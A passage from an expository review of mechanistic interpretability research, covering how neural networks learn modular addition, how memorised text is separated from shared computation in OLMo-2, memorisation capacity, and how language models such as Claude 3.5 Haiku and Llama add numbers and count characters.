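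The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that, for units with this wave structure, a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of the modulus is enough for the right answer to score well above the others. They found that the number of frequencies in trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks closely followed a logarithmic curve over a wide range of moduli. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact cosets.

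One unexplained exception is an MLP with a single hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers, which uses every available frequency. If researchers add either another layer or learned vectors, it uses only a handful.

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza both implement the abstract algorithm, but the Clock multiplies where the Pizza takes absolute values.

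In a later paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute even that difference. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined the sums that enter the units' ReLUs. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. A Clock would have put them on the edge of the circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

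This evidence concerns the input to the first hidden layer, whereas Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two types by how their output scores behaved, so the papers measure slightly different things. Much of the 2023 result also still stands. Nanda and colleagues found the waves in a + b further along, in what the hidden units send to the output, and the dispute is about how the network produces those waves.

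### Why training finds waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network, with 512 hidden units and no attention, trained on all 529 pairs modulo 23. After training, each unit's input weights and output weights each formed a cosine wave of a single frequency when plotted against the 23 numbers.

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues proved that if these weights are small, the frequencies within a unit at first grow independently of one another. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its input and output waves are better aligned. Its growth also speeds up as it gets larger, so the frequency with a small advantage in the random starting weights ends up dominating the unit.

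The proof is for units that square their input, but the trained ReLU network behaved much like a network of such units. When He et al. replaced the ReLU after training, accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or |x| but fell to 4.1% with plain x. This happens because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel out across the units.

A single unit's output contains the right wave in a + b together with unwanted waves that depend on the unit's phase. With enough units and evenly spread phases, the unwanted waves cancel, which He and colleagues compare to majority voting. They also derived a formula for the output that remains. For 20 + 8, which is 5 modulo 23, it gives 10.5 to the right answer, 4.75 to 17 and 16, and −1 to everything else, up to a common scale. The two false peaks are at twice each input (40 wraps around to 17) and come from a factor that depends on the difference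 between the inputs, much like the one in the Pizza's score.

The same pattern appears in related tasks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that networks trained on a generalised form of modular addition learn one frequency per unit. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a model trained to assign values to variables and add them, and finds a hidden unit that closely matches the predicted wave. Language models also have periodic features, and represent numbers partly as points on a helix.

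Training does not guarantee waves, though. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proved that a network with a single ReLU unit can fail to settle on one frequency. From some starting weights, the unit is active for only one pair of numbers, and training soon switches it off permanently, leaving its weights spread equally over all the frequencies. An appendix first drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol describes another such unit that stays active but memorises only one entry of the addition table. These starting weights occur with positive probability. The proof rules out the simplest explanation for the waves, that training pushes every unit toward a single frequency. But a single unit could never learn the whole table, so the proof leaves open whether large networks reliably find waves.

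### When do two networks follow the same rule?

The argument over the Clock and the Pizza is hard to settle partly because researchers have no agreed test for whether two networks follow the same rule. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that does not require stating the rule. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

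Nobody can check every network, so the test uses a sample. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then compares how similar a network's activations are to those of its own variant and to those of the other network. Similarity is measured by how well a linear transformation can convert one set of activations into the other. The score is near 1 if the network is closer to its own variant only about half the time, which makes the two networks indistinguishable, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variant.

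Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. Networks using the same method scored high, while scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task that earlier studies found they solve with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

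A graded score seems to suit cases like the Clock and the Pizza better than a yes or no. The method still requires researchers to first identify which parts of a network matter for the task, and a mistake there would affect the variants and therefore the score.

Even for a single network, the question of which rule it follows may have no unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the same function as Goodfellow and colleagues' hand-built network. The network was small enough for them to test every part of it. They found that many different subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and that several assignments of logic gates to a given subnetwork's units fitted the activations.

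They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network. At most one of these accounts could be *the* explanation, and the standard tests could not identify it.

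XOR has only four inputs and two possible outputs, so a wrong description has few chances to fail. Modular addition is a much stricter test. The Fourier account uses five frequencies to approximate 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, and an unrelated description would be very unlikely to match them by chance. Still, the Clock passed several demanding tests before Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues challenged its account of the first layer.

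Méloux and colleagues consider whether explanations need to be unique. One option is to require only that an explanation predict what a network does and how it responds to changes. The Fourier account meets that standard because it correctly identifies which frequencies the network needs. The remaining ambiguity matters little in practice here, because anyone can run the network on every possible pair. Most of a language model's possible inputs will never be tested, so two explanations that fit every test so far could make different predictions about the rest.

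## Separating memorised text from shared computation in a language model

Nanda and colleagues could tell a network's rule from its memorised answers because they knew which five frequencies the rule used. Researchers have no such knowledge of a language model's rules, and the model can both reproduce some of its training text word for word and solve logic problems it has never seen. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorised text from shared computation in the weights without knowing the rules first. They ranked directions in the weights by how much the model's predictions across the whole training text depend on them, then removed the lowest-ranked directions.

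### Curvature on one passage and on many

After training, no small change to a network's weights improves the loss much, but some changes make it a lot worse while others hardly affect it. Curvature measures this difference. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. Moving the weights a small distance s along a direction raises the loss by about ½·c·s², where c is the curvature in that direction. If s is 0.1, a curvature of 100 adds 0.5 to the loss and a curvature of 1 adds 0.005.

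Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples. When a network reproduces a passage exactly, a slight change to the weights it relies on can spoil the match and sharply increase the loss on that passage. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many passages, which reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 1 on each of 10,000 passages, and another has a curvature of 100 on a single passage and 0 on the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.01. Directions that many inputs use therefore look curved, while those used for only one passage, or for none, look almost flat.

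### Removing the flat directions

Calculating this average exactly is impractical for a large model. The effect of changing one weight can depend on another, so a matrix of 10 million weights needs a table with 10 million rows and 10 million columns. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables for each matrix. One records how the activations entering the matrix vary together. The other does the same for the gradients at its output, which are the rates at which the loss changes with each output value. About 20 million tokens of text supplied both. The edit then takes four steps:

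1. Find the main directions in each table and the strength of each one.
2. Rewrite the weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one input direction and adds to one output direction.
3. Multiply the strengths of the two directions to get the piece's curvature. The result is high if the input direction is often strongly active and the loss often depends on the output direction.
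4. Keep the most curved pieces until they make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the others to zero.

The main model was OLMo-2 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and publicly available training text. The researchers edited two of the three weight matrices in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. In a nearby layer, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

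The edit doesn't need a list of passages to remove, but the researchers did use about 500 memorised passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

### What the model lost

A training passage counted as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly. In a second set, made up of historical quotes, the model had to produce the last eight tokens. Closed-book questions require the model to supply a fact itself, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer.

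| Test | Type | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages | recitation | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Historical quotes | recitation | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multistep arithmetic | arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| GSM8K word problems | arithmetic | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA | closed-book facts | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA | closed-book facts | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
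| TriviaQA with a source text | open-book | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | open-book | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| Formal fallacies | logic | 54.0% | 52.0% | 96% |
| Boolean expressions | logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, roughly equivalent to choosing among 23 equally likely tokens instead of 19. But general damage cannot explain the pattern in the table. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off, raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but left GSM8K at 61.0% and PopQA at 77.9%. The model could also still recite 60% of the historical quotes, which were not on the list.

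Curvature may not be the only way to find the right directions. The researchers also tried singular value decomposition, which ranks a matrix's directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them and requires no text. Removing the weakest directions reduced recitation to 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotes, almost the same as with the curvature edit. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B version of OLMo-2, where recitation fell to 27.7% of the quotes, compared with 39.6% using singular value decomposition.

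Merullo and colleagues expect that some of the memorised text could return with further training, and they do not claim to have erased it permanently.

### The same edit in smaller networks

Random labels make it easier to know what a network has memorised. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters, using random labels for 10% of the training images. Before the edit, the network gave the assigned label for 81.6% of these images and the correct one for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the assigned label for 3.5% and the correct one for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. It seems that the network already had the features it needed to recognise most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels overrode them.

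In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in networks small enough that they could compute each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard set of small photographs. When they kept only the about 45 most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the photographs from the noise images.

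The results were more complicated when real photographs had wrong labels. In one later layer, the separation was clear only if the researchers computed curvature from correctly labelled images. In the first layer, the relative contributions of correctly and wrongly labelled images were the same in curved and flat directions. If averaging were the whole explanation, the wrongly labelled images should have contributed more to the flat ones.

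Bernstein and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer a linear formula from examples in its input. After long training, it did well on the formulas in its training set but worse on new ones. Removing flat directions from one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new formulas, while the same edit to the attention layer in that block only made performance worse.

### Single facts as keys and values

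Earlier research tried to find where a model stores individual facts. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as key-value memories. Each hidden unit's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights act as a value that the layer adds to the token's vector when the key matches.

Kevin Meng and colleagues built on this view in 2022. They disrupted a GPT model's activations for the subject of a sentence, such as a landmark, then restored them one place at a time to see where this recovered the right answer. The most effective places included the network's middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. They then treated a whole weight matrix W as the memory, with the subject's activation vector k as the key and W·k as the value. To edit a fact, they changed W so that the same key produced a new value, v.

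The simplest such change adds (v − W·k)·kᵀ/(k·k) to the matrix. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other key k′, the output shifts by the correction v − W·k multiplied by (k·k′)/(k·k). Outputs for keys at right angles to k don't change, but if a key of the same length as k has a cosine of 0.1 with it, its output shifts by a tenth of the correction. Meng and colleagues used a refined formula that changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible, but the interference can still build up over many edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) examined a model after 1,000 edits with an existing method and found that the keys of edited facts no longer produced the values the edits had given them, and that the model's general abilities had declined.

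In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing located a fact was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. A successful edit to a layer therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact there. For longer passages, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some studies located memorised text in MLP layers and others in attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also think memorised text is hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed, even though much of it shares low curvature.

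Facts can also share directions. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B as it learned new facts and began to lose old ones. Removing one direction from the update to each weight matrix restored some of the old facts but erased some of the new ones. The edited model recalled 34% of the new facts and 88% of the old ones. The unedited model recalled only 73% of the old facts at the point in training where it recalled just as many new ones. Learning the new facts had apparently caused a shared change in addition to any changes specific to each fact.

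### How much a model can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured total capacity by training models on random sequences, which contain no rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. If a trained model can predict a sequence well enough to compress it to 100 bits, it has stored the other 604 bits.

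The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter once the data exceeded a certain size. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or 36,000 of these sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. If the estimate holds for much larger models, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text takes up around 7,000 gigabytes.

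With real text, Morris and colleagues counted as memorisation only the information that a larger reference model could not predict, to exclude general knowledge of English. Models trained on small sets of passages memorised them and did badly on new text. Loss on new text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. Models also memorised less of individual passages. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to save space by sharing information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

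Capacity depends on the model, the training and what researchers count. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per parameter for a small set of extra weights attached to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. They trained for much longer and tuned more carefully than earlier studies had, and fitted 49,920 random facts about 16,640 entities into a transformer whose single block has only 4,617 weights.

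That count leaves out the learned vectors for the entities. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 150 bits for each of the 4,617 weights, which is far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must be in the vectors, which made up 99% of all the parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger datasets, and the figure was levelling off. Their result should change what we expect from a wider block more than it changes our estimate of a model's total capacity.

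*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) more strongly challenges the idea that models generalise because they run out of capacity to memorise. Some small transformers trained on modular division had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set but generalised immediately. Song and Ye suggest that this depends on whether a model finds the rule before it finishes memorising. In their fitted formula, memorising random answers takes about 37 passes through the data if the answers fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. A model with moderate spare capacity can therefore find the rule first. Larger models memorise faster, and these were the ones that showed grokking, or delayed generalisation.

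A network with enough capacity can also learn a rule and memorise facts at the same time. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which most training labels follow a rule and the rest are random facts. The rule is the sign of a weighted sum, and a purely linear learner could not do well on both the rule and the facts. Nonlinear learners can compare a new input with each training example by its similarity ρ, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In the simplest case, an example's influence is a·ρ + b·ρ², where a and b are constants. If ρ is 0.01, ρ² is 0.0001, so the linear term dominates and the learner applies the rule. If a training input appears again, ρ² is 1 and the squared term can supply the memorised answer. How well this works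 depends on the balance between a and b.

### Why arithmetic fell with the facts

The curvature edit damaged arithmetic more than logic, even though both follow rules. In one word problem, the edited OLMo model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at 26%.

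Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations: a model of this size may have memorised many individual sums, or it may calculate using precise directions that little else in the text requires. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares the first to people's use of multiplication tables, and cites earlier work that found features for adding numbers in specific ranges. Such features would fall between a list of sums and a general rule.

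The edit cannot distinguish these explanations, because average curvature measures how much of the text uses a direction. A rule for addition could cover every possible sum and still look flat if few of the 20 million tokens involved sums. In Nanda and colleagues' network, every input was an addition problem, so the rule should look highly curved. One possible test is to recompute the curvature on text full of varied sums. A shared rule should then look curved, while separately memorised sums should still look flat. Larger models may also differ. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that a larger model can learn parts of the data that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training.

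Facts show the reverse effect. After the edit, accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on company chief executives. The researchers ranked kinds of fact by how common they are, using an approximate measure from an earlier OLMo model. Common facts may survive because the model uses the same directions to recall them in many passages, even though each fact is still just an association.

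Some facts also follow from others. For example, "A is a sibling of B" implies that B is a sibling of A. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers needed less width to memorise facts with a regular structure, such as sibling pairs, than to memorise random facts. With less thorough tuning, the models needed as much width for both.

Even word-for-word recitation can depend on general abilities. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* argues that it is hard to prevent because it is entangled with ordinary language modelling. One of the memorised passages in the OLMo experiment was a list of numbers that rose by ten, including 127, 137 and 147. The edited model correctly continued with 157, 167 and 177, and departed from the training text only after the list started again from 008.

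## How language models add and count

Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether their language model had memorised individual sums or learned to calculate them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "36+59=". Their company, Anthropic, released this small commercial model in October 2024.

### Two paths to 95

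To add 36 and 59, the model works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would have given the same answer.

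When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same set of features as before. The description is right about adding 6 and 9, but the model uses its estimate of the sum's size instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned its method of adding separately. Asking a model for its rule is therefore a poor substitute for tracing its computation.

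Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for "6 plus 9" a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in the addition table for single digits. The model needs this intermediate step for the same reason that a single unit cannot compute XOR. If a feature for "the sum is 5" took its input directly from the two numbers and turned on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to turn on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four inputs and so give the feature the same total input.

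A lookup-table feature stores one fact that helps with many problems. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year, because volume 1 appeared in 1960 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

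### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as features, but it does not show how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. A transcoder learns to reproduce the MLP layer's output from the same input, with only a few of its many features active at a time, so it can take the layer's place. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features gets its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

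The resulting replacement model behaves somewhat like the original. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors and copy the original model's attention patterns, so that the outputs match exactly on that prompt.

With the corrections and the attention proportions fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8. An attribution graph shows the active features as points and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential points and arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph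 explains by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand. Others can build such graphs for open models with the software package *circuit-tracer*.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the features for rough size disrupted the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence for two separate paths, but they don't show that the researchers can predict exactly what each feature does.

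### What the graphs leave unexplained

Because the method copies the attention proportions, a graph can show that information about 36 reached the equals sign but not why an attention head moved it there. For some prompts, the graph therefore leaves out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

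The corrections have no interpretation. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and for one deliberately garbled request, corrections made up nearly everything the graph showed at the prompt's tokens. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on one feature switching another off.

A transcoder can also reproduce the right outputs by different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose steps are known. The cross-layer transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which the usual penalty for having many active features can encourage. For 36 +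 59, the evidence that there are two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many steps each path has.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition is an unusually favourable case, because researchers can plot a feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5 until they plotted its activation this way. They expect such mistakes to be much harder to catch for features with less exact meanings, such as those involved in refusing a request.

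### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by examining how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

In all three models, a straight line combined with four circles approximated the activations for a number well. The positions on the four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively, so the circle with period 10 represents the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole combination a helix, which is the shape of a circle stretched along a line. Describing a number this way takes nine values, one for the line and two for each circle.

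A model can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. The table shows this for 36 + 59, with angles as fractions of a full turn.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1, same as 0 | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5, same as 0.5 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | about 95 |

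Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, so that circle is more useful for estimating the answer's size than for finding the exact answer. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same angle on every circle, and only the line can distinguish them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they could run GPT-J on 12 + 59, replace the activations for 12 with those for 36, and measure how much the score for 95 rises. At the most effective layer, the real activations raised the right answer's score by an average of 8.34. The helix approximation raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. An approximation using the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and one using a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers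 in shuffled order had no useful effect.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the problems, with the others held at their average activations. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of that performance. They could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices into the helix for the sum. That helix also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which was the best of the three models at adding and may use other methods as well.

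Circles seem to make addition more reliable. GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line, with a fit of 0.997 out of 1, but adding positions along that line would get fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right. GPT-J gets over 80% right. Its mistakes also fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% exactly 10 too high, which a correct last digit combined with a poor estimate of size would explain. The two paths in Haiku could fail in the same way. A failure to carry does not explain these errors, because they were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

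### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at individual neurons and came to a different conclusion. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers accounted for 96% of performance, measured by the right answer's score. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep performance high.

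Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it adds a little to the score of the correct answer, 158, and neurons that respond to other properties of the problem do the same. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Their program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

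They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the heuristic should help with fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems. The remaining accuracy probably came from the other heuristics that apply to each problem. Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but those neurons supported the right answer less in total.

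Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia saved during training and found that these heuristics developed gradually. Even in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no earlier method that the heuristics replaced, whereas in grokking a rule replaces memorised answers. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of sums.

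### Where the accounts agree

The two studies share two models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot explain the disagreement. Much of it seems to come from describing the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account and a detector of position on the period-10 circle in the other. Similarly, each hidden unit in the modular addition network favours certain answers, but together the units carry out a precise rule. Finding narrow neurons therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm. The 91% figure also depends on categories that Nikankin and colleagues chose by looking at the neurons' activity.

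Ameisen and colleagues found some features in Haiku that resemble the heuristic neurons and some that have the periodic patterns Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Others, such as a feature for numbers starting with 95, do not fit the circles, so the helix is probably an incomplete description. It is still unclear whether all the parts form one method that works for every sum.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the neurons and the circles more directly in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. In one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that help compute sums. The neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A single neuron could look like a heuristic, even though its group as a whole computes with one of the circles.

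The same neurons help answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle of 12 on which language models represent the months. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, which made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, which has the same position as 14 on every circle whose period divides 100.

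The model sometimes gets the sum right but the month wrong. Among month questions that it answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the copied activations still produced the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. This is good evidence that the model uses the same addition rule for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. It also shows that finding a circle in a model's activations is not enough to conclude that the model calculates by moving around it.

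These findings may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. The models in the helix and heuristics studies treat every number up to at least 361 as a single token, whereas Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits and must somehow recombine them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, how numbers are split determines whether periodic features appear. With single-token numbers, several strategies work, and which one a model learns can depend on the optimizer, the procedure that updates its weights.

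### Counting characters on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without their lengths in characters, so it has to learn to count characters. In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space and a full stop, the word needs 10 characters and only 8 remain, so the model predicts a line break.

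The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, describes the same curve with ten features. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The relative strengths of neighbouring features show where the count lies between them.

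The ten features are therefore separate directions that together represent a single quantity. Describing them as ten features is accurate, but treating the curve as one feature is simpler. A probe that used a single direction also predicted the count with a fit of 0.985 out of 1, so a good fit does not show that the representation is a straight line.

The curve lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head calculates its score by multiplying two vectors. If each quantity were a position on a straight line, 45 characters would score 2,250 with a line width of 50 and 4,500 with a width of 100, even though the end of the line of text is near only in the first case. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the line width. A count then aligns with a slightly larger width, so the score peaks as the end of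 the line approaches, whatever the width.

One such head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar for both. Haiku uses several heads with different rotations, and their combined output gives a more precise distance. Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text, it correctly ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't in 91% of comparisons.

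Removing the six dimensions of the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another also changed where the model broke the line. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend to the previous line break, but the researchers noticed that these heads sometimes attended to "@@" in records of changes to code. The researchers then inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, which drew the heads' attention in the same way and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

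Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the mechanism with probes but made little progress because they were testing for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for from the sparse features. They still had to identify the curves by hand, and they call for methods that find such shapes automatically.

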